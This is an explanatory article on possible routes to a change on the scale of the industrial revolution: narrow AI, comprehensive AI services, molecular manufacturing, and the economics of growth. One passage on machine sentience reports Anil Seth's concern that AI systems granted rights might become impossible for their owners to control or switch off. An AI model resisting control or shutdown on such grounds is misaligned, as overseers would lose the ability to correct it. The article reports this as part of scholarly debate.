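# Routes to civilisational transformation other than general machine intelligence

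## What counts as a civilisational transformation

A civilisational transformation is a change in how people live and produce that is comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The agricultural revolution, which began roughly 12,000 years ago, turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers. The industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century, moved production into mechanised factories and started a rise in output that has continued since. Candidates for causing a third change on this scale include AI of limited scope, molecular-scale manufacturing, engineered organisms, enhanced human brains and very cheap energy. None of these appears to require machines with human-level general intelligence, so the many forecasts that assume such machines will cause the next transformation need to argue for that assumption.

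A definition of civilisational transformation should describe the change by its effects, so that it does not assume the cause. Karnofsky (2016) did this for AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not specify how the system works, and Karnofsky says such a system might lack consciousness, emotions and many human abilities. He also lists other developments that could pass the same test, including far better control over the human body and brain, extremely cheap clean energy, and radically improved manufacturing. He concedes that the one-sentence definition leaves a great deal to judgement, and adds a more detailed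 one with concrete tests for AI systems.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that, in the organisation's experience, most people who encounter the definition underestimate the size of the change it describes. He partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions that the popular phrase implies.

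The chart draws on estimates that Muehlhauser collects in a longer study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* By these estimates, average life expectancy across the world probably stayed within a range of about five years before 1760, and by 2000 it was some 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World output per head stayed between 90 and 200 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, and reached 6,539 dollars in 2000. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused all these changes and admits that this is quite plausibly wrong, but the size of the changes does not depend on their cause.

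The industrial revolution in Britain ran from about 1760 to 1830, most of the world curves bent upwards between 1800 and 1880, and the large gains took many decades more. Someone living through the start of such a change might see nothing remarkable in the statistics. Muehlhauser therefore claims only that an AI-driven change might be more or less locked in within a couple of decades, not that it would be complete by then.

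### Levels of change

Many technologies change the world without transforming civilisation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels of change. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Abolishing electricity today, for example, would cripple hospitals and trade and very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. The levels differ in how many areas of life the change affects (breadth) and how far it moves measures of human progress (extremity).

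- *Narrowly transformative* AI could change one domain irreversibly, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative* AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity is one sign of it.
- *Radically transformative* AI could also shift the measures of progress and well-being themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

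Only radically transformative AI would bring about a civilisational transformation. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" in a stricter sense, which matches this scheme's "radically transformative" level rather than its "transformative" level. His sense is the relevant one for any comparison with the industrial revolution.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any one technology has ever produced radical change by itself. Historians dispute how much even the steam engine did alone, and radical change seems to have come from clusters of technologies together with social conditions. The two authors also observe that the levels of transformation need not occur in order. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain but did not directly lead to broader change, and radical change could in principle come without smaller changes first to give warning.

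### Intelligence, generality and sentience

The phrase "thinking machine" conflates three properties that do not always occur together. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and a system can have a lot of it in one area and none in another. General intelligence is the ability of one system to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Sentience is the capacity to have felt experiences, such as pain or pleasure. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016, was highly intelligent at Go but could do nothing else. A mouse presumably feels pain, though it cannot play Go.

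The usual terms for advanced AI concern ability, not feeling. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He also quotes a definition of high-level machine intelligence as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine could meet either standard without an inner life. Transformative AI is mostly a looser standard than these, since great ability in a few important domains might be enough to meet it.

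Intelligence is still important. A steam engine has no intelligence of its own, but people invented it, and both of the earlier revolutions spread through discoveries that human intelligence produced. The dispute is over whether the next revolution needs a new kind of general intelligence or only new tools for humans to use.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists measure change on this scale mainly by world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Growth percentages can look more alike than they are, and doubling times make the differences clearer. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at its current growth rate. It equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the yearly growth rate as a decimal.

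| Growth per year | Doubling time | When world growth first exceeded this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | around 1400 |
| 3% | about 23 years | shortly after 1900 |
| 9% | about 8 years | not yet |
| 30% | under 3 years | not yet |

The historical dates come from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), another Open Philanthropy study, which defines explosive growth as growth above 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the world economy would grow as much in a little over eleven years as it would in a century at 3 per cent.

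Present growth is far too slow to count as a civilisational transformation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Those figures already include a boom in AI investment, which IMF economists credit with offsetting some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices.

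Economic growth accelerated after 1800 and then plateaued. On the estimates in the OECD's *The World Economy*, world output grew by 1.6 per cent a year from 1820 to the middle of the twentieth century, and by 3.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1998, when it rose sixfold. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) calculate in *GDP per capita since 1820* that output per head rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010. The rise was very uneven. The richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. The series that Muehlhauser uses shows output per head rising more than thirtyfold over nearly the same period. This is about three times the rise that Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden find, which suggests that these estimates are imprecise.

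Growth forecasts depend on how much history they extrapolate from. In the countries with the highest incomes, output per head has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and extending that trend gives no transformation by 2100. But growth of world output has sped up over ten thousand years, and naively extending that trend gives explosive growth within a few decades. Davidson gives both trends some weight, with more on steady growth for the near future because its data are newer and better. The older data are weak. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* starts from World Bank figures for 1990 and works backwards using growth rates from two older historical databases, one for the years back to 1820 and the other for earlier years. The case for acceleration therefore rests partly on later reconstructions of economies that were not measured at the time.

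### How a technology raises growth

A new technology can raise growth by making an input cheaper, by letting production systems copy themselves, or by speeding up discovery. A single technology may do more than one of these, but they differ enormously in how much they raise growth.

The effect of cheaper inputs is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that energy takes 8 per cent of all spending in an economy (its cost share) and that its price halves. If everyone used the same amount as before, they would save 4 per cent of total spending, but in fact they would use more. The usual simplification is that the cost share stays constant, so buyers still spend 8 per cent of a slightly larger total and get a little more than twice as much energy. Let output be *Y* = *E*^*s* × *X*^(1−*s*), where *E* is the quantity of energy, *X* stands for all other inputs and *s* is the cost share. A constant cost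 share means that *pE* = *sY*, where *p* is the price of energy. With *X* fixed, output is then proportional to *p*^(−*s*/(1−*s*)). For *s* = 0.08, halving the price multiplies output by 2^0.087, or about 1.06.

So output rises once, by about 6 per cent, and growth then returns to its old rate from a slightly higher level. Even a hundredfold fall in the price would raise output by only about half. To lift world growth from 3 to 30 per cent this way alone, the price would have to halve nearly four times every year. Firms may invest part of the gain in new machines, which would raise output further, but with the same number of workers each extra machine adds less than the last.

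The rule fails in some important cases, and not always in the same direction:

- If the economy cannot use much more of the cheap input, its cost share shrinks as the price falls. Making the input entirely free then saves at most the original 8 per cent, which raises output by roughly 9 per cent.
- If the cheap input can easily replace other inputs, its cost share grows, and each further fall in price matters more than the one before.
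- If cheapness opens up uses that did not exist before, the old cost share gives no guide to their value. Large-scale use of steam power dates from 1770 to 1800 in the chronology that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, and the railways came a generation later. A calculation from the fuel bills of 1770 would have missed them.

Anyone who claims that one cheap input will transform civilisation has to show, besides its low price, that it can easily replace other inputs or that it has large new uses.

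Self-copying production, meaning equipment that can make more of itself with little human labour, works differently because added equipment raises output, which can include still more equipment. Ordinary investment has this loop too, but the number of workers limits it. Once every worker has a machine to run, another machine adds very little. Davidson finds that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very well for workers, because that limit disappears.

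Faster discovery affects growth by producing more ideas. In the theory Davidson favours, for most of history more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while growth in output per head has stayed constant, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. On this theory, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would speed up growth only temporarily. A lasting acceleration would require research capacity to grow with output, as population once did.

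The best-known objection to both loops is that a few essential tasks may still need people, and these bottlenecks would limit growth however fast everything else becomes. Davidson considers this objection and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also highly plausible. The objection applies equally to routes that involve no AI, since a factory that can copy nine-tenths of itself can multiply only as fast as the remaining tenth is supplied.

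### Where output misleads

World output is a useful measure because it puts an energy source and a medical advance on the same scale, but it can miss a transformation entirely. A pandemic is the clearest case. Output per head might even rise afterwards, if fewer survivors share the same land and machines, but that would not be progress. Past catastrophes give little idea of how large one must be to count as a transformation. By Muehlhauser's estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7 per cent of the world's population and the 1918 influenza about 3.3 per cent, and neither had a lasting effect on the trends he plotted. He would begin to worry seriously about a lasting reversal at 15 per cent, or about 1.1 billion deaths when he made the estimate in 2017. He admits that this figure, roughly four times the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza, is somewhat arbitrary. He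 adds that a global authoritarian regime could do comparable damage with far fewer deaths.

Changes to the human body raise the same difficulty. If people lived twice as long in good health, or suffered far less, life would be very different even if they produced no more than before. But not every major medical advance would qualify. A universal cure for cancer would add about 2.8 years to life expectancy in the United States, according to a figure Muehlhauser cites, and less elsewhere. That is small compared with the 36 years gained since the pre-industrial era.

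In both historical models, output grew without a matching improvement in quality of life. Karnofsky guesses, on his blog Cold Takes, that life got noticeably worse with the rise of agriculture, as more people came to live under harsh hierarchy and even slavery, although technology and incomes were slowly improving. The evidence for that period is thin. A 2022 post on an LSE economic history blog makes a similar point about early industrial England, where higher material living standards did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours. Muehlhauser's six measures capture some of what output per head misses by adding life expectancy, extreme poverty, energy use, military capacity and democracy. He found no usable long-run data on how happy people were or how far they trusted one another, so even the industrial revolution's effect on either is unknown.

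## AI systems without general intelligence or sentience

Narrow AI performs well only in a limited set of tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-known example. Whether such systems could transform civilisation depends on how much of science or the economy they could change without a single machine that can do nearly everything. Karnofsky's one-sentence definition of transformative AI leaves this question open. His more detailed definition is specific enough to check for hidden assumptions about general ability or feeling.

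### Karnofsky's detailed definition

For Karnofsky, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI that can do everything human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop another technology, where people later credit that technology as the main driver of a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
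- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a change itself.

Each of these is a test of what the systems can do and what happens as a result, so none requires consciousness. A machine that designed a revolutionary battery would pass whether or not it felt anything.

The scientific test does not require general intelligence either. Reading papers, forming hypotheses and designing experiments take a wide range of skills, but a system could have all of them in battery chemistry and still be unable to draft a contract. Karnofsky includes AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science and has little ability elsewhere. According to *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom similarly describes "domain-specific" superintelligences that vastly outperform people in one field and are useless outside it. The word "unaided" makes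 Karnofsky's test stricter than the underlying idea, since he thinks people working with such a system might make faster progress than the system alone. He insists on the word to distinguish these systems from the research tools of 2016.

Surveillance requires an even narrower range of abilities. Its main obstacle has been the labour of interpreting huge amounts of data, and software that recognises faces, voices and text can do much of that work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of existing AI could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of states, and that swarms of armed drones could change war as nuclear weapons did. They class both as narrowly transformative, and expect politics to matter more than technology to whether surveillance permanently weakens dissent. They accept that the effects could be much wider if surveillance made authoritarian rule very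 hard to overthrow, or if autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers. Narrow AI could therefore transform civilisation, but it would be only part of the cause, and the result could well be a catastrophe.

Replacing most workers takes broad ability, though many separate systems could supply it between them. Replacing them might also not transform civilisation. Suppose an economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, machines take over half of the work at negligible cost, and all the displaced workers move to the other half. Output doubles, because twice as many people now do each remaining task. By Muehlhauser's figures, output per head rose more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. Machines in this example would have to take over about 97 per cent of all work to match that rise. Karnofsky concedes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other,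 but he expects that AI able to do most jobs would far surpass people in some fields, and so would probably meet one of the other tests too.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reach a similar view through a different argument. They think radical transformation would most likely come from AI that can perform most economically relevant tasks, either as one human-level system or as many separate ones. Earlier revolutions seem to have needed clusters of technologies, and AI arguably produces such a cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn.

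### Could specialised machines triple growth?

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in an online discussion which technologies other than AGI could make the world economy double in under eight years. That means growth above 9 per cent a year, about three times the usual modern rate. He listed cheap energy, cheap raw materials, robots, self-driving cars, 3D printing and narrow AI, and found none of them convincing, though narrow AI seemed the most plausible. He struggled to say what narrow AI would do. Driving and manufacturing seemed too small to produce that much growth, and he suspected that AI able to invent new products would also invent AGI.

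Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that past accelerations came mostly from many improvements that built on one another. In the industrial revolution, specialised machines such as mine pumps and locomotives took over physical work from people and animals, and no universal machine was needed. Christiano expected computers to take over mental work in the same piecemeal way, through a long list of tools suited to the details of each kind of work rather than through any single technology short of AGI. He expected the software industry to grow a great deal as a result, and machine learning to make it more productive.

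The two also disagreed about how unusual such an acceleration would be. Kokotajlo observed that growth in the United States had hardly changed in 200 years, although energy and materials had become much cheaper. Christiano thought the United States was a poor guide, because in 1800 much of its growth came from colonists taking new land. He preferred to look at output per head in Britain, the leading economy after the industrial revolution, and checked the result against France.

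| Period | Britain, growth per year | France, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.4% | 2.8% |

British growth therefore rose sixfold in 150 years without any intelligent machines. It tripled between the two halves of the twentieth century, the size of change Kokotajlo had asked about. But Christiano warned against reading too much into that comparison, because the years from 1900 to 1950 were unusually bad and some of the later growth may have been recovery. Measured from 1850–1900 instead, growth rose 2.4-fold over a century. These figures make another doubling of growth over several decades believable, but they are weak evidence for a tripling in less time.

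Rapid growth is also possible without new technology. In the same data, China's output per head grew by 6.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2016, while the country was largely adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. Kokotajlo accepted that the world economy might grow by more than 9 per cent a year for a few years if poorer countries suddenly adopted the best available methods. He doubted that they could do so quickly, and such growth slows once they have caught up.

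### Why software has not raised growth so far

Kokotajlo's first objection to Christiano was that computers had been automating mental work for about seventy years, while growth had, if anything, slowed. Anyone who expects more software to speed up growth has to explain why past software did not.

Part of the explanation is that steady growth already depends on steady automation. In the simple economy above, if people still do a share *r* of all tasks, output per worker is proportional to 1/*r*. If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining human work each year, output per worker grows by about 2 per cent a year indefinitely. Growth speeds up only if the rate of automation rises. On this account, computers could have done a great deal of work since 1950 without speeding up growth, if they merely replaced older sources of progress as those ran out.

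This answers the objection that past software is evidence against Christiano's theory, but it gives no reason to expect faster growth. At 2 per cent a year, the work left to people halves every 35 years. For output per worker to double every eight years, that work would have to halve every eight years. Automation would have to be more than four times as fast, and stay that fast as the remaining tasks became harder.

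Even very successful narrow automation can be hard to see in world output when it affects one sector at a time. Kokotajlo guessed that machines now did at least 90 per cent of the manufacturing work that people had done fifty years earlier, and that this had not come close to doubling world growth. Another participant answered that automating 90 per cent of the work raises productivity only about tenfold, and only in one sector. A tenfold rise over fifty years is 4.7 per cent a year, which would add only about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy if manufacturing took a fifth of all spending throughout.

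Slow adoption further hides a technology's effect on growth. Information technology modestly raised American productivity growth in the 1990s, but firms took many years to buy computers, retrain staff and reorganise their work. If every firm had gone in a single year from having no computers to using 2020's computers as well as firms did in 2020, growth in that year would have been enormous. Kokotajlo noted a similar delay with steam, as British growth stayed close to its old trend for about a century after James Watt's engine appeared around 1775. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention economists who think AI is going through a similar "productivity paradox", in which large gains come only after the technology has matured and people have developed other inventions around it.

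World growth figures for 2026 do not yet show an acceleration. At the rate the International Monetary Fund forecasts for the year, output would take about 23 years to double, nearly three times as long as in Kokotajlo's question. People disagree about whether the leading AI models already count as AGI. In 2023 Drexler, whose proposal for advanced AI is discussed below, cited a claim that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth still describes AGI as hypothetical. On either view, the growth figures are compatible both with a large effect after a long delay and with no large effect at all.

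Neither widespread adoption nor large gains at individual firms would settle which of these is correct. Suppose that AI makes workers who produce half of all output 20 per cent more productive, and that firms take five years to adopt it. Output would end up about 10 per cent higher, with annual growth about two percentage points faster for those five years before it returned to its old rate. To keep the world economy growing at 9 per cent a year instead of 3, a new gain of the same size would have to arrive about every twenty months. Surveys that count the firms using AI do not measure the size of these gains, because a firm that uses it to draft letters counts the same as one that has automated its design office. Faster work on one task may also add little if related tasks stay slow. A company that writes software twice as quickly sells no more of it until testing, approval and marketing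 catch up.

### One general agent or many services

Kokotajlo's second objection was that AGI could arrive before narrow AI had transformed much else. Building AGI takes only a few kinds of work, in research and programming, and if narrow AI can automate mental work at all, it could automate those jobs early. He also doubted that separate narrow systems could ever do everything, because many important jobs seem to favour a system that can draw on broad knowledge and make and adapt plans. If narrow systems did cover every task, someone could presumably connect them to make a general one.

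In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative to a single general machine. He described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Together they could perform almost any task, although no single system would need to. In a talk of the same name (Effective Altruism, 2018), he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in his term as "general" does in AGI. He preferred his term because people who say "AGI" usually mean an agent, a single system that pursues its own goals. Drexler treats agents as one of the products that the collection could supply, not as the source of its progress.

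Drexler's argument depends on the assumption that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. These include the parts of AI research that people still do, so AI would gradually automate and speed up that research too. Each improvement could then help produce others across many laboratories and tools, without any system rewriting its own code. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought automating even fairly routine searches for better designs could greatly speed up the testing and use of those ideas.

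Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that can draw on broad knowledge and still do only one thing. Knowledge of history, law and chemistry helps a translator, and a machine could draw on far more of each than any person, but its task would still end once it had turned one text into another. Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. A translation service does not need the ability to build new AI, and its developers can test a fixed version thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

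If Drexler is right, Kokotajlo's objection is weaker. A collection of services that covered nearly all intellectual work would have the economic power of AGI without being one system, so full automation would not need a general agent. The collection as a whole would still need general ability. Drexler also includes AI research among the tasks that machines take over, which supports Kokotajlo's point about timing. The period in which AI is still narrow but powerful enough to transform the economy could be short.

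Developments since then have favoured Kokotajlo's view. Drexler acknowledged in his 2023 retrospective, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 Years*, that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text, provide translation, summaries, medical answers, computer code and much else with a single general technology. Developers usually build a general model, then adapt it to narrower jobs with further training or written instructions. Drexler had also argued that a single general system would be needlessly complex. By 2023 he thought LLMs had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

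The comparison with engines fits language models less well. People pumped water with pumps rather than a universal mechanical body because pumps were far cheaper, but adapting a general language model can be cheaper than building a special system from nothing. Drexler still saw no persuasive case for preferring one powerful agent to a collection of systems with limited jobs, and he expected services such as protein design and robot control to keep using other kinds of model. Narrow uses of AI may well spread through the economy, but more and more of them will probably run on general models.

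### Why economic models leave out sentience

Economic models of growth do not include sentience. They represent a machine by the work it does and what it costs, so two machines that do the same work at the same price have the same effect on output, even if only one of them feels anything. Davidson's condition for explosive growth, for example, is that machines can substitute very well for workers. Sentience could affect growth only indirectly, either because some essential ability depends on it or because people treat sentient machines differently.

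When Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, he accepted that consciousness was mysterious but did not believe that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also separates what a system can do from whether it feels anything. He uses "consciousness" for any felt experience, pleasant or not, and avoids "sentience" because some researchers use it to mean mere responsiveness. He thinks it plausible that neither logic nor the laws of nature tie intelligence to consciousness. People tend to assume the two go together because they find both in themselves, and because they readily attribute human qualities to anything that uses language. He points out in a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), that nobody seems to claim AlphaFold is conscious, although it works in rather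 similar ways to the chatbots that some people believe are conscious.

Seth goes further and doubts that ordinary computers could be conscious at all. Many theories assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. Seth argues that consciousness may instead depend on being alive, and in particular on how living bodies constantly regulate and rebuild themselves. He acknowledges that this is a minority position. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similar point more cautiously. If consciousness involves something that no algorithm can capture, a machine might reproduce complex behaviour, and even model itself in detail, without experiencing anything. But the physical difference between a computer and a body does not by itself prove that biology is necessary.

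The outcome of this argument matters little for the economy. If Seth is right, digital machines could take over any amount of work without feeling anything. Some of those machines might have experiences if the functionalists are right, but that would not change the value of their work. A lack of sentience would limit what AI could do only if some economically essential ability required felt experience and computers could not have such experience.

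*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) connects consciousness with ability, drawing on two theories of what consciousness is for. In global workspace theory, it lets separate parts of the brain share information and hold it in working memory. In the information generation theory, it lets the brain produce coherent sequences of experience beyond what the senses supply at that moment. Both abilities would clearly help an intelligent machine, but engineers could try to build systems that share information or imagine future events without first finding out whether those systems feel anything. The theories are therefore better evidence that general intelligence needs certain mechanisms than that it needs experience.

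A broader argument starts from animals. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the capacity for rich experience may rise with general cognitive sophistication across the living world. If this connection is more than an accident of evolution, general intelligence might need the same features of a mind that produce consciousness. The paper acknowledges a risk of circularity, because people partly judge which animals are conscious by how clever they seem. Even if the connection is real, some forms of experience could depend on intelligence rather than the reverse. Seth gives the example of regret, which probably requires the ability to compare the results of different choices. Because the argument concerns general intelligence, it gives no reason to think that a system for designing proteins or recognising faces would need to feel anything.

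### What belief in machine sentience could change

People can begin to treat a machine differently without proof that it is sentient. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Few took him seriously, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. The idea of conscious AI has since become more respectable. Seth reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks conscious machines already exist, and that a group of prominent researchers called in late 2024 for the welfare of AI systems to be taken seriously.

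Seth thinks that creating conscious machines would be an ethical disaster. They could suffer, possibly in rapidly growing numbers. They would also arguably deserve rights, and their owners might then be unable to control them or switch them off, even when they acted against human interests. If people gave rights to machines that only seemed conscious, they would give up that control for nothing. But Seth, following Immanuel Kant, also thinks that people who get used to ignoring such machines' apparent feelings may become more callous.

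Such laws could also indirectly change what the growth models predict. Much of the economic case for AI depends on being able to copy a system cheaply, run it without rest and delete it when a better one appears. A rule against any of these would raise the cost of machine labour and slow the replacement of workers, whether or not the machines felt anything. Legislators might adopt such a rule even if scientists agreed that today's AI is not conscious, because it could still seem conscious to people. Seth compares this impression to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

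## Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, means building products by mechanically controlling molecules so that each atom ends up where the design puts it. Nobody has built a factory of this kind, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. Eric Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). If it worked as he describes, most physical goods would become cheaper and the factories could make copies of themselves.

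"Nanotechnology" now usually means almost any work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), including carbon nanotubes and finer computer chips. Drexler used the word in the 1980s for his own, more ambitious proposal, then switched to "molecular manufacturing" after other researchers had adopted "nanotechnology" for their work.

### From molecules to products

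Drexler's *Nanosystems* makes a more modest claim than his *Engines of Creation*. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records his account of the difference. *Engines of Creation* tried to estimate the outer limits of future manufacturing, with a looser standard of proof, and its tiny "assemblers" gave rise to the popular image of robots that can build almost anything. *Nanosystems* argues only for fixed machinery inside a factory, working with a smaller range of materials. Drexler complains that critics often treat problems with the assemblers as problems with the factory design.

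The factory would work in stages:

1. Intake machinery selects simple molecules made of common elements, such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and passes them into a sealed space that excludes everything else.
2. Conveyors carry reactive molecules to machines that are tens to hundreds of nanometres in size.
3. Each machine presses a molecule against a chosen site on the workpiece, where it forms a bond, and then pulls its tool away. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.
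4. Larger machines join the resulting blocks into bigger blocks, and so on through several sizes up to a product that a person could pick up.

Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, includes one of Drexler's designs for adding carbon to a workpiece without gripping single atoms. The tool brings up a small carbon-bearing molecule, which inserts into a strained bond on the surface. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding the molecule to it, and pulls to break the other.

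A computer would run the whole sequence from a data file, as in a 3D printer. Each small machine would do one narrow job, but a factory with many kinds of machine could make a wide range of products, including the parts of another factory. Drexler claims that these products could do whatever the products of modern industry do, and more, but he does not claim that the factory could make everything.

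The machines have to be stiff because heat keeps every part moving. A part on a mounting of stiffness *k* jitters about its average position by a typical distance of √(*k*_B*T*/*k*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a jitter of 0.02 nanometres, about a seventh of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A mounting a hundred times softer would jitter by 0.2 nanometres, enough to bring a molecule to the wrong atom. Drexler therefore wants his mature factories to use hard materials such as diamond.

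### Why small machines could be fast

Shrinking a machine shortens its movements. Suppose the tip of a mechanical arm travels at the same speed *v* whatever the arm's size, and each work cycle covers a distance proportional to the arm's length *L*. The arm then completes cycles at a rate proportional to *v*/*L*. If it also handles parts in proportion to its own size, it processes the same fraction of its own weight in each cycle. Output per kilogram of machinery is therefore also proportional to *v*/*L*, so a machine one-millionth the length produces a million times as much for its weight. If a metre-long machine took a day to process its own weight in parts, its micrometre-long equivalent would take about a tenth of a second.

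Drexler starts from conveyors that move at 10 centimetres a second. If the molecules on them are a nanometre apart, 100 million pass each machine every second. He cuts this to 1 million operations a second to allow for the many larger machines that a whole factory would need. At that rate, a factory a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. *Nanosystems* is more cautious. It claims that production systems could double their equipment in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), according to a 2015 Open Philanthropy review of the technology's risks.

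The 17 minutes are consistent with the assumed speed. A diamond cube 100 nanometres on each side contains about 180 million atoms, so a machine of that size, adding one atom per operation at that speed, would take three minutes to place as many atoms as it contains. The remaining time could go on building conveyors, frames and larger machines. The assumed speed is doubtful, however, because nobody knows whether a real machine could work that fast with very few mistakes and without overheating.

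A molecular factory needs vast numbers of machines working at once. A single machine placing a billion carbon atoms every second would take 19 million years to build a 12-gram object. Today's atom-moving microscopes are even further from being useful factories. A probe weighing a tenth of a gram and placing one carbon atom a second would need about 160 trillion years to place its own weight. Some bacteria, however, can double their mass in about ten minutes, so some form of molecular machinery can copy itself very fast.

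### Three grades of the technology

Ben Snodin, who studied the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes three grades of atomically precise manufacturing. In the table, each grade after the first includes the requirements of the one above it.

| Grade | What it requires | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Nanoscale machines of exact structure that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products of exact structure | The ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells |
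| Complex | Many very stiff parts that work fast in a vacuum and feed larger assembly machines; some imprecision allowed | None |
| Consequential | A wide range of complex, very high-performance products at 1,000 dollars a kilogram or less, with machines that make their own weight in product within three days | None |

Even the consequential grade is much less ambitious than Drexler's vision. Its three-day limit is about 26 times as long as the doubling time in *Nanosystems*. The price limit is also generous, since a 1.5-tonne car would cost 1.5 million dollars at 1,000 dollars a kilogram. A factory that only just met the standard could compete in computer chips, medical devices and spacecraft parts, but not in steel, cement or other ordinary goods.

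### From one kilogram to a tonne

Equipment that makes its own weight in products every three days can double in that time if it makes only more equipment. Ten doublings take a month and multiply the starting weight by 1,024, so 1 kilogram becomes about a tonne. After two months there would be about 1,000 tonnes, and after three months about a million.

Cost would stop this growth during the fourth month if each kilogram still cost 1,000 dollars. A million tonnes would cost about a trillion dollars, and three weeks later the total would exceed the world's annual economic output. Only a factory with much lower costs could keep growing, and it would still run into other limits.

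- *Heat and power.* Drexler expects energy use on the scale of ordinary metal production. Suppose that each kilogram takes 50 megajoules, roughly the electricity a smelter needs for a kilogram of aluminium. Doubling in three days then takes about 190 watts per kilogram, which is manageable for a single tonne. A million tonnes would need 190 gigawatts, the output of about 190 large nuclear reactors. Doubling in 1,000 seconds would take 50 kilowatts per kilogram, and the factory would have to shed most of that as heat.
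- *Feedstock.* Drexler suggests that a factory could take its carbon from the air. Air contains so little carbon dioxide that 1 kilogram of carbon would require about 5,000 cubic metres of it. Rapid growth would probably depend on richer sources that people first have to extract, purify and transport.
- *Errors.* If a machine misplaced one atom in a million, a device with 180 million atoms would contain about 180 faults. To build half of its devices perfectly, it could misplace no more than one atom in about 260 million. Drexler's answer is redundancy, so that spare parts take over when others fail.
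- *Design effort.* Copying multiplies only machines that someone has already designed. Each new product would still need a design and tests, and a larger stock of factories would not complete these any sooner by itself.

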